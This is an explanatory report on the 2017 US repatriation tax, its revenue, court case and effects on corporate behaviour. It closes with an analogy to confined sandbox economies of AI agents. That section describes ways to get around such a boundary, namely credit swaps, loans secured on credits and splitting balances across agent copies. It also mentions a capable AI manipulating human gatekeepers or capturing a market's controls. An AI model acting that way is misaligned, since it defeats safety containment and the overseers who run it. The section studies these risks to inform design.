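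The government granted an exception only for commodities and related contracts to buy or sell them, and commodity dealers and traders could not use it. It refused the other requests mainly because Congress had defined cash in the law and had included assets that might be hard to sell. It also said that an exception for money set aside for acquisitions would require complicated tracing, since a company might have mixed that money with other cash in one account. In 2005 the government had cited the same difficulty in companies' favor, when it excused them from tracing how they spent their repatriated profits.

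Some requests were more about technical uncertainty than lower taxes. The New York State Bar Association's Tax Section asked how to avoid counting the same earnings twice and how to treat arrangements in which subsidiaries pool their cash.

Companies had more success with the rules for the 2017 Act's taxes on later profits. Citing a New York Times investigation by Jesse Drucker and Jim Tankersley, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Corporation-Friendly Treasury Regulations Reducing Federal Revenues* describes an extensive lobbying campaign that won exemptions for highly taxed foreign profits and for many foreign banks. The Congressional Budget Office later cut its ten-year revenue forecast by about $110 billion, partly because of the Treasury's international rules. Congress had left many key decisions on those taxes to the Treasury, according to the Center, but had given it much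 less to decide about the definition of offshore cash.

### What companies owed and paid

The Joint Committee on Taxation forecast that the deemed repatriation would raise $338.8 billion from 2018 to 2027, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Implementation of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Deemed Repatriation Tax Presented* (2019). The IRS's *Statistics of Income (SOI) Bulletin* (2021) gives the amounts companies reported for 2017 and 2018:

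| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foreign profits included | $3.5 trillion |
| Deductions | almost $2 trillion |
| Net tax after credits | $233.1 billion |
| Paid by the time of the study | $39.2 billion |
| Left to pay in instalments | $194 billion |

The profits were well above Barthold's $2.6 trillion estimate for 2015. Two more years of earnings explain some of the difference, but the totals may also cover different companies and losses.

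The net tax was about 6.7 percent of the profits included, below even the 8 percent rate. Companies had used foreign tax credits to reduce their tax, and those with losses elsewhere could also deduct those losses from the new income, which the 2004 Act had not allowed.

The $233.1 billion is 31 percent below the Joint Committee's official forecast, but the forecast may not have been that far off. Costa and McGovern explain in *Effect of IRC Section 965 Transition Tax on Domestic Corporations* that the IRS's figure understates the effect of the tax. Suppose a company owes $100 million on its foreign profits and uses old losses to cancel it. The IRS records no net liability, but the company can no longer use those losses to reduce its tax on other income, so the government collects some of the money later through that tax. The IRS's figure also leaves out the tax owed by individuals.

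The tax was concentrated among a small number of large companies, as the benefits of the 2004 holiday had been. Costa and McGovern found that 528 corporations with assets above $2.5 billion owed 95 percent of the $140.8 billion reported for 2017. Drug makers and the information sector, which includes software and internet companies, owed about half. Drug and technology companies had led the campaign for the 2004 holiday.

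About 1,750 corporations chose to pay in instalments, postponing $126.5 billion of the 2017 total. The law passed on December 22, 2017, and most companies' returns were due the following April, but the IRS published filing instructions only in March and a guide to the calculation in April. At least 115 taxpayers paid more than their first instalment, by $2.8 billion in all, then learned that the IRS could not refund the excess until they had paid the entire tax. The last regular instalments were for the 2025 tax year and fell due in 2026.

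Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Did Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 Increase Revenue on US* (2023) found that US tax on companies' foreign profits rose after 2017 almost entirely because of this one-time charge, and that tax on their current foreign profits hardly changed.

### A tax cut or a new tax

Companies received a large tax cut compared with the old law. The 2017 Act charged 44 percent of the old repatriation tax on profits held as cash and 23 percent of it on other profits. If those proportions held for the whole $233.1 billion in tax, the old tax on the same profits would have been between about $530 billion and $1 trillion, and Congress would have forgiven between about $300 billion and $790 billion. The calculation is rough because it assumes that losses and credits from other income reduced both taxes equally.

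But companies would have paid the old tax only on profits they brought home, and they could have left many of them abroad for decades. The Joint Committee therefore forecast that the government would collect more over the next ten years under the new tax than under the old law.

Whether the 2017 Act was a tax cut or a tax increase for a company depends on how long the company would otherwise have waited to bring its cash home. Suppose a subsidiary holds $100 of profit, on which it has paid no foreign tax, in bonds that earn 4 percent a year after tax. Subpart F already taxes the interest each year, so the postponed repatriation tax stays at $35. If the parent instead pays $15.50 in 2017, it gives up money that would have grown to $35 in about 21 years. If it pays in instalments, the break-even point is about 25 years, so the Act is a tax increase for this company only if it would have waited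 longer than that to repatriate the cash at the full rate.

By Hartman's arithmetic, the repatriation tax on profits invested in a factory, by contrast, would have grown along with the profits, so an 8 percent charge was a large cut even after a long wait. But if the company was never going to bring those profits home, the charge was entirely new. The same applies to a company that had good reason to expect another holiday at 5.25 percent, although few companies could have counted on one after the 2011 campaign failed.

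The tax could appear in a company's accounts as an expense or a gain, depending on what the company had already recorded. A parent company with $100 of untaxed cash owed $15.50. If it had declared the cash permanently reinvested, it had recorded no US tax on it, so it had to record the $15.50 as an expense in 2017. If it had instead recorded the full $35 of tax in earlier years, it could now report a gain of $19.50.

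Calling the tax an increase is most persuasive when the tax is considered alone, as Reichert described it in 2015. Congress enacted it together with a much lower corporate rate and an exemption for most later dividends, and many of the companies that paid it had wanted both changes.

### Moore v. United States

The most serious legal challenge came from Charles and Kathleen Moore, who had invested $40,000 in KisanKraft, an American-controlled company that sold farm equipment in India. KisanKraft made profits but had never paid its American shareholders a dividend, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Moore v. United States* (2024). The Moores paid about $15,000 in tax on their share of those profits, as Kiplinger's *Unrealized Gains Tax Survives U.S. Supreme Court* reports, and sued for a refund.

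The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which makes such taxes impractical. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts taxes on income from this rule. The Moores argued that a gain becomes income only when the taxpayer realises it, meaning receives it or can enjoy it, and that the deemed repatriation was therefore an unlawful tax on what they owned. The government replied that the amendment does not require realisation, and that KisanKraft had in any case realised the income when it earned its profits.

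The Roosevelt Institute estimated that the companies would have gained $271 billion if the Court had struck down the tax for corporations as well, far more than the $15,000 at stake in the case itself. The estimate is higher than the net tax the IRS counted for all corporations, perhaps because some company estimates were provisional or left out losses and credits. Bloomberg reported that the US Chamber of Commerce and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, were among the groups that urged the Court to take the case. A broad ruling for the Moores could also have threatened subpart F, which had taxed shareholders on undistributed foreign profits since 1962.

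The Supreme Court upheld the tax on June 20, 2024, by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress may attribute a company's realised but undistributed income to its American shareholders and tax them on it. Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moore v. United States*.

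In 1913 Congress chose to treat a company as separate from its shareholders, which made deferral possible. Kavanaugh's reasoning treated that separation as something Congress could set aside. Since KisanKraft had realised the income, the majority did not have to decide whether the Constitution requires realisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization” to Tax* (2024) notes that the Court left that question open. The answer matters most for proposals to tax wealthy people each year on the rising value of shares they have not sold.

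## What companies did once the profits were free to return

In 2018, the first year after the 2017 Act, American companies received a record $853.4 billion in dividends from their foreign subsidiaries. But the subsidiaries earned more than $500 billion in new profit that year, so the total profits they had reinvested abroad fell by only about $295 billion. That total has grown every year since.

### How much came home

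The table shows dividends to American parents and the part of each year's profits that subsidiaries kept. The negative figure for 2018 means the subsidiaries paid out more than they earned.

| Year | Dividends to US parents | Profits kept abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $853 billion | −$295 billion |
| 2019 | $396 billion | $145 billion |
| 2020 | about $299 billion | $172 billion |
| 2021 | $313 billion | $253 billion |
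| 2022 | $346 billion | $236 billion |
| 2023 | $388 billion | $202 billion |
| 2024 | $328 billion | $282 billion |
| 2025 | $328 billion by September | $219 billion |

The last column adds up the quarterly amounts in *Rest of the World; U.S. Direct Investment Abroad*, from the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank's FRED database. The dividends come from several Commerce Department releases, and the department often revises them heavily. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2022) first reported that dividends fell by $65.2 billion, or 21.8 percent, in 2021, which implies a drop from about $299 billion to $234 billion. A year later, it put the 2021 figure at $313.3 billion (Bureau of Economic Analysis 2023). The figure for 2023 was $285.3 billion in *Direct Investment by Country and Industry for 2023* (Bureau of Economic Analysis 2024) and $387.7 billion in the latest tables (Bureau of Economic Analysis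 2026).

Smolyansky and colleagues calculated that companies brought home about 78 percent of their offshore cash in 2018, based on the first estimate of $777 billion for that year. About two thirds of the $777 billion, $510 billion, arrived in the first half of the year. The 78 percent is the year's dividends divided by the cash held at the start of the year, but some of those dividends came from profits earned in 2018.

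President Trump's forecast that $4 trillion would return has the same problem. Dividends from January 2018 to September 2025 came to about $3.3 trillion, not far short of his figure. But over the eight years to the end of 2025, subsidiaries kept about $1.2 trillion more in new earnings than they paid out of earlier profits, so as a group they could have paid every dividend from new earnings.

Much of the money came from places with low taxes or many holding companies. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, affiliates in Bermuda paid $231.0 billion in dividends in 2018 and affiliates in the Netherlands paid $138.8 billion, together nearly half of the first estimate of that year's total. In 2019 affiliates in Ireland paid the most, $85.8 billion, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) reported, and total dividends were still more than twice their average for the ten years before the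 Act.

The change lasted. American companies left abroad profits equal to about 63 percent of their total income from foreign investments from 2010 to 2017, and about 36 percent from 2019 to 2025. The income figures come from FRED's *Primary Income Receipts* and include some interest.

After the 2004 holiday, by contrast, companies quickly went back to accumulating profits abroad. In a slightly different series, FRED's *Current receipts from the rest of the world*, the profits they kept abroad fell from $188 billion in 2004 to $11 billion in 2005, then rose to $235 billion in 2006. They were $384 billion in 2017 and only $314 billion in 2024, although foreign income had grown. This is what one would expect from Hartman's argument, because the 2004 tax cut was temporary and the 2017 cut was permanent.

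Tax returns seem to conflict with the Commerce Department's figures. *Did Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 Increase Revenue*, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's study of IRS data, found that dividends to US parents fell by half after the Act (Arnon 2023). The two sources probably differ because they define dividends differently. Once the United States has taxed a subsidiary's profits, the tax code generally does not treat a later payment of those profits as a dividend, but the Commerce Department still counts it. After 2017 the United States had already taxed most of the money, through either the deemed repatriation or the new minimum tax. Arnon also found that the drop, of more than $50 billion, began in 2017 before the new rules applied, which suggests that companies were holding back dividends until Congress acted.

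### What the largest cash holders did

Smolyansky and colleagues compared the 15 nonfinancial companies with the most offshore cash with the other nonfinancial companies in the S&P 500. Both groups received the lower corporate tax rate, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect the freed cash, although the largest holders were also unusual in other ways.

Share buybacks at the top 15 companies rose from $86 billion in 2017 to $231 billion in 2018. They more than doubled relative to assets, as did the gap with the other companies. Dividends to shareholders hardly changed.

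The evidence on investment is less clear. Capital and research spending at the top 15 rose by 25 percent in dollars, compared with 10 percent at the other companies. But the top 15's spending had already been rising for several years, both in dollars and relative to the others, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. These companies could also borrow cheaply before 2018, as Apple had done.

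The top 15 reduced their debt by $84 billion, while the other companies added $157 billion. The top 15 also sold a net $115 billion of securities after years of buying, and their cash and short-term investments fell by $110 billion. These last two reductions total $225 billion, close to what the top 15 spent on buybacks, but the amounts shouldn't be matched dollar for dollar because the companies had other income and expenses. The comparison also covers only one year, and a new factory can take longer to plan and build.

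### Freed cash and lower tax rates

The 2017 Act let American multinationals use their old foreign profits at home, lowered the tax rate on their domestic profits, and let them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they bought it. A lower rate or a faster deduction raises the after-tax return on a new machine, but access to old foreign profits does not. Economists had raised this objection before the 2004 holiday.

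In *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity*, Albertus, Glover and Levine (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the freed cash by comparing companies that gained more access to foreign money with companies that gained less. They found no increase in capital spending, employment, research or acquisitions, even among companies that seemed short of funds. Companies paid about a third of the new money to shareholders and kept about half as cash. This was a stronger test of the promise made in 2003 than the holiday itself, because this time companies had no deadline or spending conditions and could expect continued access to their foreign profits.

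*Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential corporate tax returns to study the Act's other incentives. It compares companies whose taxes on new investment fell by different amounts. A company with the average tax change increased its domestic investment by about 20 percent relative to one with no change. That figure is a difference between companies, and the paper's estimate of the long-run effect on the domestic capital of US companies is much smaller, about 6 percent.

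The two studies are compatible because investment rose where Congress made new projects more profitable, but did not rise measurably where it only gave companies access to their offshore profits. The growth in investment after 2017 probably came from the parts of the law that made new projects more profitable rather than from repatriation, which some politicians credited.

The freed cash may still have made some companies' domestic investment less dependent on their domestic cash flow. Blouin, Krull and Robinson (2023), in *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act and Investment Efficiency*, used confidential data on the assets of foreign affiliates. After allowing for the tax each company owed on the deemed repatriation, they found that companies brought home more if they held more of their permanently reinvested earnings in cash. Before the Act, domestic investment depended more on domestic cash flow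 at companies with above-median amounts of such cash than at other companies, but this difference disappeared afterwards. A later abstract, *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act and Internal Capital Market Efficiency* (2025), reports the same pattern.

Suppose such a company earns $100 million at home in a good year and $60 million in a bad one. Before the Act, it might have invested $50 million in the good year and $40 million in the bad one, even with plenty of cash in Ireland. With access to that cash, it could invest $45 million in both. Its average investment would be the same, but it would no longer have to postpone good projects in bad years. A study that tests only for higher investment would miss this benefit. The change is consistent with lockout having harmed companies before 2018, but the Act changed so much else that the freed cash may not be the only cause.

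### Japan and Britain

Japan and Britain stopped taxing most foreign dividends in 2009. Japan exempted 95 percent of dividends from foreign companies in which a Japanese parent held at least 25 percent, and Britain exempted most foreign dividends in full. Neither country made a large cut in its corporate tax rate at the same time or taxed the accumulated profits, as the United States later did, so their reforms are a better test of the effect of exemption. The main complication is that both reforms took effect during the financial crisis.

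Hasegawa and Kiyota (2017), in *The Effect of Moving to a Territorial Tax System on Profit Repatriation*, found that the response in Japan depended on a subsidiary's retained earnings. Subsidiaries with large retained earnings significantly increased their dividends. Egger, Merlo and colleagues (2015), in *Consequences of the New UK Tax Exemption System*, found that British-owned foreign subsidiaries also paid more to their parent companies and invested less. The lower investment fits the earlier American evidence that a repatriation tax led some managers to spend too freely abroad.

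Arena and Kutner (2015), in *Territorial Tax System Reform and Corporate Financial Policies*, found that the affected companies in Britain and Japan held less cash and paid more to shareholders, but did not significantly increase domestic investment. The result in the United States after 2017 was similar, although the sums were far larger.

One drawback of exemption was that it gave companies more reason to move profits abroad, because their home government would never tax those profits. Langenmayr and Liu (2023), in *Home or Away?*, found that British and Japanese multinationals reported more profit in low-tax countries after the reforms. Congress tried to prevent this in 2017 by combining its exemption with a minimum tax.

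### The minimum tax that replaced deferral

The 2017 Act's exemption for most dividends requires a holding of at least 10 percent. The Act also introduced a yearly US tax on most profits of foreign companies that Americans control, whether or not the companies pay dividends. Congress called these profits "global intangible low-taxed income", or GILTI, although the tax also reached profits unrelated to patents or other intangible assets.

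From 2018 to 2025, a company calculated the tax by first subtracting 10 percent of the value of its subsidiaries' tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, from their profits. It then deducted half of the remaining profit and applied the 21 percent tax rate to the other half, for an effective rate of 10.5 percent. Finally, it reduced the resulting tax by 80 percent of the foreign tax on those profits.

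The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 changed each step, starting in 2026. Companies can no longer exclude a return on tangible assets. They deduct 40 percent of the profit instead of half, which makes the rate 12.6 percent, and they can credit 90 percent of their foreign tax. Congress also renamed the income "net CFC tested income", after the controlled foreign corporations that earn it.

The table shows the US tax on $100 of foreign profit, measured before foreign tax:

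| Foreign tax paid | Tangible assets abroad | US tax, 2018 to 2025 | US tax from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | $10.50 | $12.60 |
| $0 | $400 | $6.30 | $12.60 |
| $10 | None | $2.50 | $3.60 |
| $15 | None | $0 | $0 |

The second row shows why many economists disliked the old exclusion. A company that built a $400 factory in a country with no corporate tax could exempt $40 of profit from the US minimum tax. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the 2017 Act gave some multinationals large incentives to add foreign capital, and that their foreign capital rose substantially. They also found that companies' foreign and domestic investment tended to rise together, so a factory abroad did not necessarily replace one at home.

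The 2025 law raised the tax rate from its 2025 level, but by less than the 2017 Act would have. That Act had scheduled an increase to 13.125 percent for 2026, with a less generous credit. The new law also lets companies allocate less of their American interest and research expense to foreign income when they calculate the limit on the credit, which reduces the tax for many of them. It made permanent the 2006 exception that lets one foreign subsidiary pay another without triggering subpart F.

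Companies still calculate the minimum tax for all countries together, so they can cross-credit much as they did under the old repatriation tax. But they can no longer postpone the tax by leaving the money abroad. A company with $100 of untaxed profit in Bermuda owes $12.60 in US tax for the year it earns the profit, and nothing more if it brings the cash home.

### Whether profit shifting fell

Companies still save tax by moving profits abroad, but less than before. A company that moves $100 of profit from the United States to a country with no corporate tax now pays $12.60 instead of $21, a saving of $8.40. Before 2018 it could postpone $35 of tax, perhaps for decades. Since 2018 companies have also paid a reduced US rate on some profits from foreign customers, which gives them more reason to keep patents in the United States. That rate was originally 13.125 percent and is now about 14 percent.

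Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2022), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies?*, found that the share of profits American multinationals booked abroad fell modestly after the Act, by 3 to 5 percentage points. Part of the fall came from a few large companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook, that moved intellectual property back to the United States. The Act therefore seems to have brought some profits back, but multinationals continued to book about half of their foreign profits in tax havens.

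Some companies still saw an advantage in having a foreign parent. In March 2018 Dana, an Ohio maker of vehicle parts, planned to buy part of the British company GKN and move its headquarters to the United Kingdom. Strategic Finance's *Is Cash Still Trapped* quotes Dana's finance chief as expecting the move to save about $600 million in tax over several years, even under the new law. GKN accepted another offer and the plan fell through.

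### What still keeps money abroad in 2026

American companies' direct investment abroad reached $7.14 trillion at the end of 2025, up $438.1 billion from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). Holding companies accounted for 45.8 percent of it. The total includes money that parents put into their subsidiaries as well as profits the subsidiaries kept, so it is not comparable with the $2.6 trillion of undistributed earnings in 2015. It does show that companies kept expanding abroad after they could freely take their profits home.

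Most of the reasons companies now have for keeping profits offshore are ordinary business ones. A subsidiary needs cash to pay its staff and suppliers, and a growing one may have better uses for its profits than its parent does.

Foreign governments can still tax a dividend. Moss Adams' *How Multinational Companies Can Use Cash Repatriation as a Tax Planning Strategy* (2020) gives the example of a Chinese subsidiary, which may have to withhold Chinese tax, normally at 10 percent, from a dividend to its American parent. If the dividend qualifies for the American exemption, the parent cannot credit this tax against its US tax, so a $100 dividend leaves it with $90. If the United States has already taxed the profits under the minimum tax, the parent may be able to credit part of the withholding tax.

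A withholding tax creates a small version of the old lockout, because the company can postpone the tax by leaving the money in China. Hasegawa and Kiyota found evidence of this in Japan, where dividends from subsidiaries with large retained earnings became more sensitive to foreign withholding taxes after the 2009 reform. By Hartman's argument, companies that hope for a lower treaty rate have the most reason to wait.

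Local rules can also hold money back, and the United States cannot remove them by changing its own tax law. Chinese companies must generally put 10 percent of their after-tax profits each year into a reserve until it equals half of their registered capital. They must also show they have paid their taxes before a bank will send a large dividend abroad. Other countries ration foreign currency in a crisis.

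### Where the lobbying went

Companies no longer have a reason to ask for a repatriation holiday. Their international lobbying now focuses on the rates and definitions in the yearly taxes and on what foreign governments may charge them.

The largest dispute has been over the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax in every country where they operate. If a company paid less somewhere, other countries could collect the difference, even on profits it had earned in the United States. American business groups objected that their members would face this tax on top of the American minimum tax.

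In 2025 Republicans in Congress drafted a tax law that included a retaliatory tax on investors from countries with such rules. They dropped the retaliatory tax after the G7 group of rich countries agreed in June to exempt American-owned groups from the main rules for collecting the difference. A wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. It gave American multinationals much of what they had asked for, although the threat of retaliation probably mattered more than their arguments.

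The exemption does not cover a country's own top-up tax on profits earned within its borders. Ireland introduced one at 15 percent in 2024, and Bermuda, which long had no corporate income tax, began charging large multinationals 15 percent in 2025. An American company that pays Bermuda $15 on $100 of profit earned there can credit $13.50 of it against the $12.60 it would owe under the American minimum tax, so it pays the United States nothing on that profit.

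Companies also lobby the Treasury over how to apply the 2025 changes and a separate tax that Congress passed in 2022, a 15 percent minimum on the profits that the largest companies report to shareholders. Abroad, they oppose the taxes that some countries charge on digital businesses' revenue.

The amounts at stake are still large, but they no longer build up from year to year as they did under deferral, because a company that fails to win a lower rate pays the tax on that year's profits. American companies earned $660.1 billion on their foreign investments in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. A change of one percentage point in the minimum tax rate would be worth at most roughly $7 billion a year to all of them combined, and less after foreign tax credits.

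## What the case suggests about confined economies of AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks, including buying and selling, with little supervision. Some AI researchers have proposed giving them their own economy, with a boundary that limits what passes between it and the ordinary economy. If a company's agents earned money behind such a boundary, the company would own a balance it could not freely withdraw, much as American multinationals did before 2018. The behavior of those multinationals may therefore suggest how the owners of agents would behave, but this is an inference from one country's tax history, and nobody has tested it.

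### Sandboxes and permeability

The proposal comes from *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside, and vice versa. If the boundary is fully permeable, the agents are taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to this outcome.

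They want a less permeable boundary mainly to contain failures. Automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. AI agents could cause similar crashes, which might spread to the ordinary economy. But agents also have to deal with people and businesses outside the boundary, so "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

One possible boundary is a currency that only agents use. Each user might start with the same amount, which their agent could spend on computing power or data. Owners might be able to exchange this currency for ordinary money, with some human oversight and rules that keep the exchange from undermining the boundary.

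*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, proposes letting money and information through only at monitored gates, with people checking financial transactions before they take effect outside the market. The market is valuable because it can affect the world, but every channel out is also a route for harm, which the paper calls the "leakage problem". The human checkers might be unable to keep up with the volume of requests, or a capable system might manipulate them. Many of the proposed safeguards do not yet exist in developed form.

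Later proposals differ on who should own the money. Under *AESP* (2026), a human sets limits on agents' spending and must approve any payment outside them. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents hold wallets and assets independently of any human operator.

### Whether any value is locked in yet

As of December 2026, no agent economy is known to hold a substantial balance that the people and companies deploying its agents cannot withdraw. The best-measured payment system for agents, x402, mostly uses USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Owners can move USDC to another wallet or sell it.

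Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain network in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. Of that value, 54 percent was money that wallets paid to themselves or circulated within closed groups. In one case, an operator supplied money to 337 wallets, which paid it to a hub the operator also ran. The hub then returned $408,848, or 98 percent of what it had received, to the original funder, so that money was not trapped.

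The amounts are also small. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted $639,049 of x402 payments on Base over 30 days in summer 2026, averaging 5.5 cents each. Both studies measured payments, not the balances in agents' wallets, so small locked balances could still exist elsewhere.

Other projects connect agents to ordinary money and goods. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a product that lets AI assistants trade and move money (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which agents managed users' real money. In *Project Swap* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had agents trade books that its employees wanted to give away, so that each employee could take one home.

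### The two cases part by part

| Part | Offshore profits before 2018 | A sandbox with a restricted exit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Profits kept in foreign subsidiaries, about $2.6 trillion in 2015 | Credits or money that agents have earned and not withdrawn |
| Owner | The subsidiary, under its American parent's control | Usually the deployer, but possibly the agent |
| Barrier at the exit | US tax of up to 35 percent | A fee, limit, delay, human approval or ban |
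| Who can change it | Congress | A private operator, a regulator or several parties together |
| Gain from changing it | Less tax on the money brought home | More value from each credit withdrawn |

Congress taxed repatriated profits to raise revenue, not to keep the money abroad, so in 2017 it could replace the tax with a compulsory charge that companies owed wherever the money was. A sandbox operator could similarly charge agents when they earn money instead of when their deployers withdraw it. Deployers would then have no fee to avoid by waiting, but they could also withdraw money freely, which defeats the purpose of the barrier if the operator wants it to contain a crash.

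### Whether deployers would press for an opening

A multinational's stake in a tax holiday was the cut in its tax rate times the profits it would bring home. A deployer's stake in an opening would also grow with its balance, but it depends on what the credits are worth inside the sandbox:

gain = B × (e − u)

Here B is the number of credits, e is what each credit would fetch outside after any fee, and u is what each is worth to the deployer inside. If u exceeds e, the deployer gains nothing from an opening.

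Suppose a deployer has 10 million credits and could sell them for 95 cents each after an opening. If it needs computing power and each credit buys 90 cents' worth, it gains only $500,000 by selling. If it already has most of the computing power it can use, each credit may be worth only 20 cents to it, and the gain is $7.5 million. The gain from an opening could grow faster than the balance, because a deployer with a large balance runs out of good uses for its credits. *ClawCoin* (2026) proposes a currency tied to the cost of computing, which would keep credits useful to deployers whose agents still had work to do.

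Credits may also be worth much less outside than their owners expect. Suppose an operator has issued 100 million credits, promised a dollar for each and kept only $20 million in reserve. If everyone tries to leave, the first 20 million credits redeemed will use up the reserve. Large holders might then oppose a general opening and ask for early access for themselves. Offshore profits were different because they were mostly ordinary financial assets and businesses, and one company's dividend did not use up the money behind another's.

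If agents' credits have no value outside the confined economy, deployers have little reason to lobby for a way to move them out. The comparison therefore works best if agents hold ordinary money, or credits that someone can reliably redeem for it.

### Who could open the boundary

Companies that wanted a tax holiday had to persuade a majority in Congress, where unions, small businesses and rival companies could object. A private operator could change its exit rules without public debate, even though a crash might harm people who had never used the sandbox. *AgentCity* (2026), a design not yet tested in experiments, gives control of the basic rules to five people voting by majority, so a deployer would need to persuade only three of them. *AgentCity* acknowledges this concentration of power, and *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful human interests, or the agents themselves, could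 capture the market's central controls.

An operator might resist if it earned interest on the balances or feared a run on its reserve. Or it might give in before anyone lobbied, to keep large customers from moving to a more open competitor. Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single actor controls how permeable the whole agent economy is. An operator with strict rules may therefore achieve little if its rivals are lax.

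Operators of a sandbox built for safety have a better reason to refuse to open it than Congress had to refuse a tax holiday, but the harm from opening it may be harder to show. In 2011, opponents of a second holiday could point to an official estimate that it would cost the government $78.7 billion. A sandbox operator would have to weigh deployers' immediate gains against the uncertain risk of a crash, and much of the harm might fall on others.

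### Waiting for a better exit

A deployer that expects the exit fee to fall has a reason to leave its money inside the sandbox, just as multinationals left profits abroad when they hoped for a lower tax. A temporary opening could strengthen such hopes, as the 2004 holiday seems to have done. But a sandbox operator, unlike Congress, can make credits expire. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on community currencies, local money meant to support a particular community, which recommends quick circulation to prevent hoarding. A deployer would not wait years for an opening if its credits expired in a month, though it might convert them into another asset inside the sandbox.

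Large balances would not prove that deployers were waiting for withdrawals to become easier, since agents may save for other reasons. Human households typically spend only 20 to 50 percent of a windfall, according to *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), a study of 100 AI agents running a simulated economy. Agents that saved as people do would build up balances even if nobody expected easier withdrawals.

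### Ways around the boundary

Deployers could find substitutes for withdrawal without changing any rules, as Apple did by borrowing at home and Hewlett-Packard did with short loans from its subsidiaries. A deployer might borrow dollars from an outside lender and pledge its credits as security. It could also arrange a swap:

1. The first deployer has a million credits and wants dollars.
2. The second deployer needs credits and pays the first $900,000 by bank transfer.
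3. The first deployer's agent sends the million credits to the second deployer's agent, supposedly to pay for a service.

The sandbox's records show an ordinary purchase, and no credits have crossed the boundary. Swaps and loans of this kind could make the boundary less safe than it appears. If the credits collapsed in value, the outside lender could lose money, which would spread the crash to the ordinary economy. The substitutes for repatriation mainly cost the government tax revenue, but similar arrangements in a sandbox could defeat the purpose of the boundary.

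Withdrawal limits may also fail if they apply to each agent separately. Hewlett-Packard could keep borrowing because the loan limits applied to each subsidiary. A deployer with $1 million and a monthly limit of $1,000 per agent could divide the money among 1,000 agents and withdraw it all in a month. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) points out that familiar economic institutions suit people, who each remain one person and cannot copy their skills. Artificial agents need not be constrained in these ways, so splitting a balance among copies could be much easier than setting up new subsidiaries.

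*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. The operator of a confined economy could then set limits by owner, but it might still miss a swap between two different owners. Identifying who controlled each wallet made a large difference in the x402 data. It took 112 paying wallets to account for more than half of the payments, but only three payers after Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by who ran them.

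This expectation probably carries over best from the tax case because it doesn't depend on a political campaign, though it still requires an outside buyer or lender who values the credits.

### Conditions on released money

An operator might let deployers withdraw money only for an approved purpose, such as safety research. Because money is fungible, this condition might do little to raise total spending on safety research, even if the operator carefully traced each dollar. The condition would have more effect on an agent that owned its wallet and had no other money.

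Rules on what agents do inside the sandbox may work better, because an operator can observe that behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforceable public rules against collusion in simulated markets. The agents changed their behaviour in response to the rules and incentives, without the system rewriting their proposals.

### What would confirm or refute the comparison

| Expectation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
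|---|---|---|
| Larger balances increase pressure for an opening | Deployers ask for easier exits as their balances grow, compared with similar-sized companies that have little inside | Deployers with large balances are indifferent or opposed |
| Hope of an opening encourages accumulation | Withdrawals fall when an opening seems likely and recover when the hope fades | Balances do not respond to news about exit rules |
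| Substitutes for withdrawal appear | Outsiders buy credits privately or accept them as security for loans | Nobody outside will pay for credits |
| Conditions on spending are weak | Deployers that withdraw money spend no more on the approved purpose than similar deployers that do not | Their total spending on it rises by about the amount released |

Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, for example with agents managing a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. In such a trial, an operator could promise some deployers, chosen at random, a fixed exit fee and tell the others that the fee might fall. If the second group kept more money inside the trial economy, the uncertainty would be the likely cause. Researchers could not run this experiment on the repatriation tax, because every company faced the same uncertainty about what Congress would do. A small trial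 would be less useful for studying lobbying, since deployers with little money inside would have little reason to campaign.
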